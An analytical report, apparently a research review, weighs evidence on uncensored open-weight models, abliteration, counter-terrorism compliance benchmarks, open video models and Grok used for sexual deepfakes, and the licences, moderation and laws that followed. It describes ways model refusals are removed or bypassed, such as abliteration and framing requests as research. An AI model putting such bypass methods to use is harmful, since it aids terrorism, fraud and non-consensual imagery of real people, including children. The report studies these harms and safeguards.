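The three studies report how many uncensored derivatives each model family has, but not how many derivatives it has in total, so they can't settle whether people choose which families to uncensor only by popularity. If people did, uncensored versions should make up about the same share of derivatives in every family. Without the totals, a family with many uncensored versions might attract them unusually often or might simply have many derivatives of every kind.

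### Do stricter refusals attract more removal?

Many makers of these modified models say they removed refusals because they found them annoying, so a developer that trains its model to refuse more might lead more people to modify it. In the simple model of a user's choice, stricter refusals raise *v*, the value of what is missing. The effect should be strongest when the model refuses harmless requests, such as help with a crime novel, because far more people want that kind of help than want help committing a crime.

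The counts so far offer little evidence that stricter models get more uncensored versions. In Sokhansanj's test, the unmodified Qwen models answered even fewer unsafe requests than the unmodified Llama did, yet Llama had several times as many uncensored versions. But Llama had been popular for longer, and five unmodified models are too few to compare strictness.

Refusals may also be harder to remove from some models than from others. The share of uncensored models based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, and Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's refusals may be unusually difficult to remove, though people may just have lost interest in Phi. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that newer models kept more of their refusals than their predecessors did in some families and fewer in another. Training refusals more thoroughly might therefore make them harder to remove, raising *c*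 as well as *v*, and the two increases would have opposite effects.

No study has controlled for popularity, size, licence, release date and difficulty of removal all at once. Nor has any separated refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones, though that distinction probably matters most to users. A developer could learn a lot by releasing two versions of one model on the same day, identical except for how often they decline borderline requests, and counting the uncensored derivatives of each. Comparing successive versions of a model after its developer relaxes the refusals would be easier but less reliable, since the new version usually improves in other ways too.

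### What removal costs in quality

Removing a model's refusals reduces its general ability only slightly, as far as anyone has measured. That was true of OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss, and Perplexity reported the same for the reasoning of R1 1776, though both companies had far more resources than a hobbyist. In Sokhansanj's test of public models, 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense and another 0.6% were technical errors, while the unmodified models produced no errors. The paper cites earlier research for its claim that modified models perform about as well as their originals on harmless tasks, because all 50 of its own requests were unsafe.

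Removing refusals can also change behaviour unrelated to refusing. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and abliterated models from two families on a decision task with no objectionable content. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so abliteration had no refusals to remove. Even so, the abliterated versions were more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, although the same maker had modified both with the same method. The researchers had predicted only the change in optimism before the experiment, so the other findings need to be replicated.

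Removing a chat model's refusals may make its answers sound more certain than they should, a change that standard benchmark scores would not reveal. People who use the model for erotic stories may never notice, but those who ask it whether to take a medicine or make an investment could be worse off.

Compliance scores are also a poor measure of answer quality, because a model that gives wrong instructions for a crime still counts as fully compliant. Neither Sokhansanj nor Lin and colleagues had experts check whether the harmful answers would work.

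### The counter-terrorism benchmark

In a test published in July 2026, the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how useful the answers were. It put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, including two abliterated open models. According to its report, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), about a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they began with a refusal and then supplied the material anyway.

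The two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These figures are roughly consistent with Sokhansanj's average of 80%, though two models are a small sample. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, while the two abliterated models and two from Mistral ranked last, so the ranking did not separate open models from closed ones.

The results for ordinary models matter just as much for judging what removal adds. When the testers presented the same request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A person willing to lie about their purpose could therefore get help from many models without modifying anything. For that person, switching to an abliterated model raises the chance of an answer from about 42% to 89% or more, and for someone who states a harmful aim openly it raises it from about 17%. (Both averages apparently include the abliterated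 models, so the true starting points are a little lower.)

Each test consisted of one question in English, with no second attempt after a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism therefore describes its results as a conservative minimum. Repeated attempts only help against a model that sometimes refuses, so they would presumably make the ordinary models look worse and narrow the gap between them and the abliterated ones. The test also covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives and obtaining firearms.

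The organisation also keeps a list of more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to over 70 deaths. The published summary does not specify how many of those tools were open-weight models, or how many of those models were uncensored, so the list cannot show whether removing refusals contributed to any of the deaths.

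### What downloads measure

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, at a time when a single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which comes to about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of these downloads, and most of the ten are general-purpose models that nobody had altered to remove refusals.

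Neither study could correct for repeat downloads, which Longpre and colleagues did using Hugging Face's internal records. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it every day, while a criminal may download it once and use it for a year. The totals also leave out copies passed between friends.

It is also unclear which versions people download. Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1% of downloads to compressed models, the copies that 10a Labs focuses on, but 21.5% to a single uploader that 10a Labs identifies as the largest maker of compressed copies. The two figures are unlikely to both be right, and the 10.1% figure depends on labels that many uploaders leave out.

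Even an accurate count of downloads would not distinguish harmful use from curiosity or legitimate work. The website would record the same thing for a novelist, a security tester, a fraudster, and someone who asks a few outrageous questions out of curiosity and then deletes the model. Online services could look for signs of abuse in their customers' requests, but they rarely offer these models. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through a large service that provides access to many companies' models.

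Applications are closer to actual use because someone has made the effort to build them. But most of those on GitHub appear to have few users. The 1,643 that 10a Labs found have about 11,600 stars (user bookmarks) in total, or roughly seven each, and the sexual role-play and storytelling applications average fewer than four. The paid services that Lin and colleagues found probably reach more people, and their customers at least want the product enough to pay for it.

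Direct evidence of criminal use still comes mostly from individual cases. The NPR story on WYSU mentions a man in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing, and a forum user who wanted help with scam calls and was recommended a tool that removes refusals. The first case rests on the man's own claim and the second is only a request for advice, so neither shows that a model gave the person anything they could not have got by rewording a question to an ordinary chatbot. Investigators who seize an offender's computer could sometimes find out, since programs for running models at home often save the conversations. A survey of people who download uncensored models would help describe the harmless users, who may be the majority, but few fraudsters would answer honestly.

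## 2025 to 2026: Open video models and sexual content

In 2025 open video generators became good enough to produce realistic sexual deepfakes, much as image generators had in 2022. Kamachee and colleagues did the main study of which ones people use for sexual content. They argue that a developer who releases the weights of a strong video model without effective safeguards foreseeably contributes to abuse. Their figures only partly support this, because Wan leads two of their three counts and its developer, Alibaba, had reported filtering its training data.

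Many of these models can animate a photograph. The photograph provides the person's likeness, so users don't have to train an adapter on that person first, as they did with Flux. The model only has to add the movement and the nudity, and filtering targets the nudity.

### Ten models on three sites

Kamachee and colleagues began with every general-purpose video generator on Hugging Face from 2024 or later that had over 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They grouped versions and derivatives by developer, which left ten families. Because this method selects for popularity, the sample would not include any video model that a filter had made as unpopular as Stable Diffusion 2.

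The researchers searched Reddit for each model's name in three general forums about AI art and three sexual ones, and counted the results. On Civitai and the archive of its models, they searched with the site's NSFW filter off and then on, and took the difference as the NSFW count. They also counted videos on Civitai, using three explicit search words to find the NSFW ones. The ratios below divide a model's share of the sexual material by its share of the rest, so a ratio above 1 means the model is more prominent in sexual material than elsewhere. The last two columns show what each developer reported about sexual content.

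| Model | Reddit, sexual forums | Reddit, other forums | Ratio, Reddit | Ratio, models on Civitai and archive | Ratio, videos on Civitai | Filtering of training data | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% | 15.8% | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence | No mention |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% | 24.0% | 1.90 | 0.89 | – | No mention | No mention |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% | 8.7% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | No mention | No mention |
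| Stable Virtual Camera | 4.7% | 10.1% | 0.46 | – | – | No mention | No mention |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 2.3% | 7.7% | 0.30 | 0.71 | – | No mention | No mention |
| CogVideoX | 0.6% | 7.9% | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 | By email only | By email only |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | No mention | No mention |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% | 10.9% | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | No mention | No mention |
| Cosmos | 0.1% | 6.0% | 0.01 | 0.83 | – | No mention | A paragraph or more |
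| SeedVR2 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.00 | 0.82 | – | No mention | No mention |

Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together account for 86% of hits in the sexual forums and 40% of hits elsewhere. On Civitai and the archive, Wan alone accounts for 62% of NSFW model hits and 41% of other model hits.

Wan's ratio of 1.04 for videos is close to the highest it could have been. Wan generated 90.6% of the ordinary videos, so even if it had generated every NSFW video, its ratio would have been only 100/90.6, or about 1.10. Comparing Wan with all the other models combined avoids this ceiling. Wan generated 15.9 times as many NSFW videos as the other models and 9.7 times as many ordinary videos, so its lead was about 1.6 times as large in NSFW videos. The same calculation for HunyuanVideo gives 1.5. People who make sexual videos do favour Wan, but they use it mostly because it is the most popular video model on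 Civitai.

The search terms add some noise because "Wan", "mochi" and "Cosmos" have other meanings. Mochi 1's 13.6% of ordinary model hits on Civitai may include characters or rice cakes called mochi. Stable Virtual Camera, a tool for showing a scene from new angles, ranks fourth in the sexual forums on Reddit, most likely because Reddit's search matched the word "stable" in posts about something else. If so, Stable Video Diffusion's figures are probably too high as well.

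Kamachee and colleagues also left out videos made by animating AI-generated images, though they describe these as a substantial fraction of AI videos online. They counted sexual content in general, assuming that the same models are used to make non-consensual imagery.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) later checked that assumption against real abuse, using 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, from an anonymous forum where people ask others to make sexual images of someone. The study found 15,902 AI-made images and 8,203 videos. Commercial detection software, applied to five frames of each video, attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo, the second most common model. About 60% of the videos depicted people who were not celebrities.

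This supports the finding about Wan but not the one about Stable Video Diffusion, though the software's attributions are estimates. Stable Video Diffusion must have made less than 7.3% of the videos, unless the software failed to recognise its output. Its technical report dates from 2023, so many of its Reddit hits may be old posts about a model people no longer use.

### Does reported filtering predict use?

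The two models whose developers reported filtering have very different ratios on Reddit. Wan 2.1 has the highest ratio, although Alibaba reported, in a single sentence, filtering "inappropriate content based on computed NSFW scores". CogVideoX, whose developers mentioned filtering only in a short email to the researchers, has a ratio of 0.08. The eight models whose developers did not report filtering have ratios from zero to 1.90. One of them, Genmo's Mochi 1, has a ratio of 0.05 on both Reddit and Civitai, although Genmo reported no filtering, no testing and no licence term about NCII.

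Licence terms are no better a predictor. Five of the ten licences prohibit NCII, and Stable Video Diffusion's has two sections on it. None of the ten developers reported training a model to suppress sexual content or resist tampering, nor did any report a staged release, in which the developer gives limited access and watches for misuse before publishing the weights.

The models' quality and purpose seem to explain more of the ranking. SeedVR2 restores existing footage, and NVIDIA built Cosmos to simulate the physical world for robots. Few people would choose either to make pornography, regardless of what was in the training data.

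LTX-Video is harder to classify. Its ratio is one of the lowest on Reddit and the highest for models on Civitai and the archive, but only 0.17 for videos on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues include it among the models that people use disproportionately for NSFW content, but of their three counts, only the one for models supports this. The high ratio in that count comes from small shares, 5.9% of NSFW model hits and 2.5% of the others. It may also reflect a weakness of the model. If LTX-Video generates nudity badly, people have a reason to publish adapters that add it, and if those adapters also work badly, people will publish few videos made with them. A count of sexual derivatives can therefore rise because a model lacks sexual content, which is the opposite of how Kamachee and colleagues interpret it.

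Wan is an awkward case for Kamachee and colleagues, who reply that nobody can judge Alibaba's filter from a one-sentence description. This is a fair point, because Stability AI could have written the same sentence about both Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, though it loosened the filter considerably between them. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers, and only CogVideoX's replied. The European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* entry likewise records no description of the data sources for Wan 2.2.

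But the reply also weakens Kamachee and colleagues' own claim, because the reports are too thin to show whether Alibaba filtered well or badly. They infer poor safeguards partly from heavy sexual use, as they did with SDXL, so no result could count against the claim. A direct test would give all ten unmodified models the same requests for adult nudity and compare how often each succeeds, as other researchers did with Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. If Wan failed most of them, its popularity would be due to people who modified it.

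In that case, Wan would be the clearest example so far of users restoring what a developer removed. It was much better than its open rivals, which made the effort worthwhile, and Cui and colleagues note that people can fine-tune it to produce sexual content despite the reported filtering. If the unmodified model already fulfilled most of the requests, however, users had little to restore.

The concentration of use is stronger evidence that developers' decisions matter. When one or two model families account for most sexual videos, a decision by one or two companies affects most of the people who make these videos. The study can't show which decision would have helped.

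### The argument from existing models

Kamachee and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting a common objection to filtering, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. The objection is that one unfiltered model makes everyone else's safeguards pointless, because anyone who wants the filtered content can use that model.

One argument for safeguards is that many offenders are unskilled minors, who may give up if abuse takes more effort. Safeguards also prevent accidental harm, help stop abusive tools from becoming mainstream and make it easier for the law to single out people who deliberately get round them. The first widely available model also shapes what users expect and what hobbyists build, so a careless release can do damage for years. The paper's example is the LAION-5B dataset, whose cleaned version came too late for models that people still use.

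LAION-5B can support either side, since it also shows that a later, cleaner release doesn't displace an earlier one. The same largely happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for images. Video has gone differently so far. Stable Video Diffusion came first, but by early 2026 Wan accounted for two-thirds of the videos that Cui and colleagues collected. People evidently switch when a new model is good enough. An old unfiltered model still offers only its old quality, so the safeguards on the next strong release affect how much abusive videos improve.

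### The comparison with piracy

The evidence from digital piracy is the only part of the reply with numbers. Kamachee and colleagues cite two studies. In one, removing links to pirated copies raised legal sales by 11–14%. In the other, users made more legal purchases when search engines ranked pirate sites lower. Both suggest that small obstacles change behaviour.

The percentage rise in legal sales can differ from the percentage fall in piracy. Suppose a film has 1,000 buyers and 1,000 pirates, and sales rise by 12%. If all 120 new buyers used to be pirates, piracy has fallen by 12%. If there were 5,000 pirates, the same rise in sales would mean a fall of only 2.4%. Applying a figure for legal sales to abuse therefore requires knowing how many pirates there were.

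Film pirates also have a lawful way to get the same film. Someone who wants a sexual video of a classmate has no lawful way to get one, so they must either give up or look harder. A teenager acting on impulse may be quite likely to give up, but an offender with a fixed target is less likely to. The comparison with film piracy best fits people who want AI pornography of nobody in particular, because they have plenty of legal alternatives, but their behaviour matters least here.

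Unskilled offenders don't need to find a model, because they can ask someone else to make the images. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, requesters post a photograph and a small group of skilled users make the images for free. The most prolific of them produced 780 items. Filtering a model makes more work for these skilled users, who are the least likely to be deterred, but doesn't change what requesters have to do. Deleting models also had less effect than it might appear, since 63% of the NSFW models shared through an archive linked on the forum had been deleted from their original site at least once and were still available. Requesters still face some obstacles, because they have to find the forum, post in public and hope that someone answers.

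### Grok before and after December 2025

Grok, a closed model, provided a better test of whether effort matters. The chatbot runs on the servers of its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, which had deliberately allowed Grok's video generator to produce sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues included Grok in their Reddit count in November 2025 for comparison. It accounted for 12.7% of the hits in the sexual forums, and they reported a ratio of sexual to other hits of 0.58 for Grok, 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion.

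Those ratios are on a different scale from the ones in the table. Wan's 1.39 and Stable Video Diffusion's 1.04 are both about 0.55 times their table figures, which is what would happen if the paper had divided raw hits here instead of shares. Converting Grok's figure in the same way gives

0.58 / 0.55 ≈ 1.05.

On that reading, Grok was about as prominent in the sexual forums as elsewhere. It ranked below Wan and Stable Video Diffusion but above the other eight open models, even before the events that made it notorious.

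Users of Elon Musk's social network X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted over 4.4 million images from the account in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They analysed 525,000 of the images with two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

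The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%. The group classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and extrapolated to a total of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its definition covered men and children as well as women and included people in swimwear or underwear, which explains at least part of the gap.

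The group also estimated that Grok had made over 23,000 sexualised images of children. That estimate is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but 23,000 is a central estimate, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

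Cui and colleagues found about 590 sexual images and videos a day on the forum they studied. Grok posted around 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, some 340 times as many. Most of the forum's material is probably far more explicit, and nobody can count what people make with open models but don't share. Even so, no public collection made with open models had approached the scale of abuse caused by Grok, a closed model.

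Open models that could do the same thing had been available for years, but most of the people who used Grok in those nine days had presumably never used them. They joined in when it took one sentence typed into an app they already had open. This supports the argument from effort more strongly than anything in the piracy studies. But effort was not the only difference, because Musk's posts also made the practice famous, and part of the appeal was humiliating somebody in public, which a private model doesn't offer.

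Grok also shows that a closed developer can restrict a model after release. On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell considerably. About a week later it barred requests to Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private. Alibaba could not have imposed even these partial limits on copies of Wan that people had already downloaded.

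xAI had the means to act sooner. Vergnolle cites reports of internal documents that say Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that xAI had removed its guardrails or never built them. The link between a developer's choices and misuse is much easier to see with Grok than among the ten open models, because the product stayed the same while the rules changed. It is unknown whether the abuse moved to open models after January, since Cui and colleagues began collecting data on 27 January and have no earlier figures for comparison.

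### AI videos of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counted 13 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, according to its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). This 26,362% rise is its most quoted figure on AI video. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* gives a final 2025 count of 3,443, about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos its analysts assessed that year.

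The number of videos did grow, but the percentage increase is large mostly because there were so few at the start. The foundation also reports a more than 550-fold increase in Category A, the most severe class in British law. About 2,230 of the 2025 videos were in that class, so there must have been about four in 2024. The share of videos in each class is more informative. In 2025, 65% of the AI videos were in Category A, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos.

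AI material as a whole grew much more slowly. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 AI images and videos for 2025, 14% more than the year before. Of these, 4,586 were still images, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The 2024 total would have been about 7,040, nearly all of it images, so the number of images fell by about a third while the number of videos rose sharply. Offenders may have moved from images to video, or analysts may have found different collections in the two years. One large collection can change the totals substantially, since all the AI material in 2025 came from 491 reports, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

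The number of images has since risen again. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the foundation assessed 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Those half-year figures don't include video.

These counts don't include which model made each video, so they can't show how much of the growth came from Wan or any other open release. The foundation's analysts describe two ways offenders produce the videos. Offenders make and share models of known victims, which requires weights they can modify. They also use the many websites that turn one photograph of a child into a video, and they don't need to know which model a site runs on.

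### Wan after version 2.2

Alibaba launched its next major video model, Wan3.0, in August 2026 without publishing the weights, at first only for approved applicants, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn*. The article suggests that Alibaba was limiting demand while it worked out its computing costs. If so, this was a commercial decision, though it resembled a staged release. DataNorth's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0 video model* confirms that Wan 2.2 is still the latest open model in the series.

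Wan 2.2 remains available under a permissive licence, along with everything people have built on it. People who already use the older versions for abuse can therefore continue, even though Wan3.0 is closed. They won't get the newer model's improvements unless another developer releases an open model of similar quality or Alibaba polices its own service as loosely as xAI did.

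## 2025 to 2026: Licences, hosting sites and laws after release

In 2025 and 2026, developers set terms for using published weights, hosting sites deleted derivatives, and governments penalised the people and companies involved. The deletions also affect the evidence on filtering. Many counts of derivatives come from Civitai, and a model may have few sexual derivatives there because the site removed them.

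### Stability AI's ban on sexual content

Stability AI banned sexual uses of its technology from 31 July 2025. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits NCII and any "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence", which includes legal pornography. The ban extends to people who run the weights on their own computers, but the policy's only general penalty is losing access to the company's products and services, which hardly matters to someone who already has the weights. Stability AI could also sue for breach of the licence, though, as in 2022, it can't see what people generate at home.

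The policy did affect Civitai, a company that Stability AI could easily hold to its terms. Civitai said in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would delete images rated R or above (partial nudity and up) that were made with the affected models or their derivatives. Fewer than 6,000 images qualified. Civitai also withdrew 563 derivatives from its online image generator, where it said they had seen "very limited use", but people could still download them.

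The affected models included Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Stable Video Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and SDXL's derivatives were unaffected, probably because of their licences. The policy mentions people who run weights under three licences that Stability AI uses for newer models, but version 1.5 and SDXL were released under older, more permissive ones.

The ban therefore missed the models that people used most for sexual images. The number of images Civitai deleted under the new policy was roughly 1% of the number of results Kamachee and colleagues got for version 1 and SDXL when they searched for nudity.

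### Payment companies and the ban on real people

Payment companies had more influence over Civitai than Stability AI did. The site sold a virtual currency, at 1,000 units to the dollar, which users could spend on generating images or offer as a reward for work they requested. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 of these offers, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 43% included a sample image rated R or above, and 323 were for depictions of identifiable real people. Some of those 323 were for explicit depictions of them, which the site's rules already prohibited.

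In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, including depictions of incest. It also stopped people from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from payment processors. Civitai still lost its card processor and stopped taking card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

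On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, famous or private, clothed or not. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says that specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks, and that the site had to finish it that week. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. Three days before the announcement, President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing NCII. But the Act doesn't require sites to delete clothed pictures, so the payment companies' demand better explains the ban's timing and breadth.

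Training-data filtering can't stop people from making adapters of real faces, but a hosting site can refuse to distribute them.

### Copies on Hugging Face

Civitai left the banned models available to their uploaders for a short time before deleting them. Users had begun organising an archive earlier in May, when the site first said its rules would have to change, and they worked faster after the announcement. By July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is perhaps one in seven of the more than 34,000 such models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted before the ban. Other makers moved to a rival site, which restricted depictions of real celebrities in July, also under pressure from payment companies.

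Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without the subject's explicit consent, but it was slow to remove these models. The AI news site Transformer found them still available more than a week after 404 Media's report. One, which depicted an actress as a teenager in sexual content, had been on the site for almost five months. Hugging Face removed some of the models, but not all, after Transformer sent it a list of links, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company had told the reporters to flag any violations they knew of, and did not answer when they asked whether it looked for such models itself.

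Eleven months later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of political figures. Most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still existed, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

User reports work badly when the files are hard to recognise. Wang and colleagues traced archived copies of restricted image models to 942 repositories on Hugging Face. About 80% of the repositories had a missing or empty description, and only 12% carried the site's label for adult content. A moderator who searched descriptions for suspicious words would miss most of them. But because the repositories belonged to only 424 accounts, Hugging Face could have removed many files by investigating the accounts instead of waiting for complaints about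 each model.

### Uploads before and after the new rules

No published study has compared uploads or downloads of real-person models before and after the May ban. The closest measurement is by Wang and colleagues, who counted new Civitai models that advertised prohibited or restricted uses and found 451 in April 2025 and 446 in May. They conclude that the stricter rules introduced in April had little effect on uploads.

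These figures are poor evidence about the ban on real people, which Civitai announced only nine days before the end of May. The researchers collected data until May 2026, so the counts may leave out models that Civitai had deleted by then. Most of the models in the collection are advertised for generating pornography or copyrighted characters, and only 935 of the 23,947 were labelled as depicting real people.

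The ban seems to have had some effect. Hawkins and colleagues' count from before the ban was over 30 times as high as this one, even though this one covers eight sites. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues searched for words associated with prohibited uses and would have missed many adapters named only after an actress. But the search method alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

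The April rules also prompted people to copy models. On 24 April, the day after Civitai announced the rules, a separate archive site added so many Civitai models that they make up about half of the collection's models dated to that month. People seem to have been making backups rather than leaving Civitai, since uploads there barely fell and everything on the archive is a copy from another site. Wang and colleagues, however, call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish.

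The archive still gave access to 997 models that Civitai had removed. What share of all removed models this represents is unclear, because a model deleted everywhere would not appear in the data. Someone who wants to restore the missing content with a banned model now has to find a surviving copy, which takes more effort than clicking a link on a popular site but much less than training an adapter.

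### Hosting tools that people use online

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small applications that people use through a web browser. A Space can check each request and picture. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology companies, examined nearly 500 Spaces in mid-2026 and found that only 3% showed any sign of checking their output (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). The group also tested nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, and seven readily undressed her.

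The researchers then set up Spaces of their own, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded what people asked for. About 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Multiplying the two gives

0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 0.61,

so about three in five of all requests were attempts to sexualise somebody. Women were the targets in 95% of these cases. These are shares of requests, not of visitors, and a few persistent people could have raised them. Some visitors may also have come because other services had refused them. Even so, the results show that an image editor can attract heavy abuse without anyone promoting it for that purpose.

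Senator Margaret Wood Hassan questioned Hugging Face about the findings in a letter of 30 July 2026, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She cited a WIRED report that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards but said it was technically impossible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. That may be true, since each Space runs its own code, but Hugging Face could still require image editors to include a filter before it lists them. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

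Other companies also run derivatives for their customers. Wang and colleagues found that two commercial services offered 3,930 of the models in the study's collection through APIs. Customers could use these models without downloading them, but could not switch off an output filter if the service applied one.

### What the site rules did to earlier counts

Kamachee and colleagues compared derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and SDXL after Civitai had changed its rules. The rules can't explain why version 2 had so few sexual derivatives, because the ban on content depicting real people applied to every model and Civitai did not list version 2 among those affected by Stability AI's policy. If anything, the ban made the gap look smaller, because version 1 and SDXL had far more derivatives that could be removed.

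The ban may have distorted the NSFW shares more. Few real-person models carried a tag for nudity, so deleting them would raise the NSFW share of the models that remained. Suppose Civitai deleted 20,000 untagged derivatives of version 1 (an invented number). Version 1's NSFW share before the ban would have been

37,075 / (112,700 + 20,000) ≈ 28%,

compared with 33% afterwards. The true difference from version 2's 17% may therefore be somewhat smaller than the later figures suggest.

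Site rules are a bigger problem for comparisons involving newer models. Civitai temporarily banned Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, and since July 2025 it has not allowed new sexual images made with version 3 or 3.5. A low count for those models on Civitai is therefore poor evidence that their filtering worked. The same rule may help explain why Stable Video Diffusion was prominent in Reddit's sexual forums but not among sexual models on Civitai.

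Anyone who repeated Hawkins and colleagues' count on Civitai today would probably find hardly any deepfake adapters for any model, regardless of how its developer filtered the training data.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a US federal crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images (NCII), including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, sites that host users' content must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against sites that don't comply.

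Both parts of the Act are in force, but they apply to images rather than models. A hosting site might have to delete a sample picture from a model's page, but not the adapter that produced it. The Act therefore gives developers no direct reason to filter training data, though it may make hosting sites more cautious.

### The British law and safety testing

Britain's Crime and Policing Act, passed in 2026, makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers anyone who fine-tunes a model for this purpose or knowingly passes it on. The law gives developers of general-purpose models little reason to filter, because the original model does not count as made for abuse when someone else adapts a copy.

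The Act's provision for safety testing may matter more to developers. It allows the government to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can generate CSAM, which would otherwise be a crime. The provision does not require such tests, but an authorised tester could check directly whether filtering reduces a model's ability to produce abuse images and whether fine-tuning restores it. Creţu and colleagues had to use a harmless stand-in for these images.

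Arkansas has a narrower exemption for testing. Its 2025 law against possessing AI-generated CSAM exempts material viewed during good-faith AI safety evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences*. The bill, Arkansas General Assembly's *HB1877* (2025), defines adversarial testing as work done in collaboration with an AI developer, so an independent researcher the developer had not invited might not qualify. A state exemption also gives no protection against federal charges.

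No prosecutions under the British offence seem to have been reported yet. Britain has also passed a ban on distributing tools for making non-consensual sexual images of adults, but Transformer reported in June 2026 that the government had not yet brought it into force.

### Reasonable safeguards in Arkansas

Arkansas Act 827 goes further by allowing lawsuits against developers of general-purpose image generators. The governor signed it on 17 April 2025, and Recording Law's *Arkansas Deepfake Laws* gives 5 August 2025 as the date it took effect. The Act, Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (2025), makes it a crime to create or distribute a realistic sexual deepfake without the consent of the person depicted. It also lets the state's attorney general sue the "provider or developer" of the technology used if a prompt-based generator produced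 all or most of the image and the company lacked "reasonable safeguards" against such images.

Victims can also sue, and the section on their claims doesn't mention safeguards. Read literally, it would let a victim sue a developer that had taken every precaution. A court might apply the safeguards condition to these claims too, but developers could not count on that.

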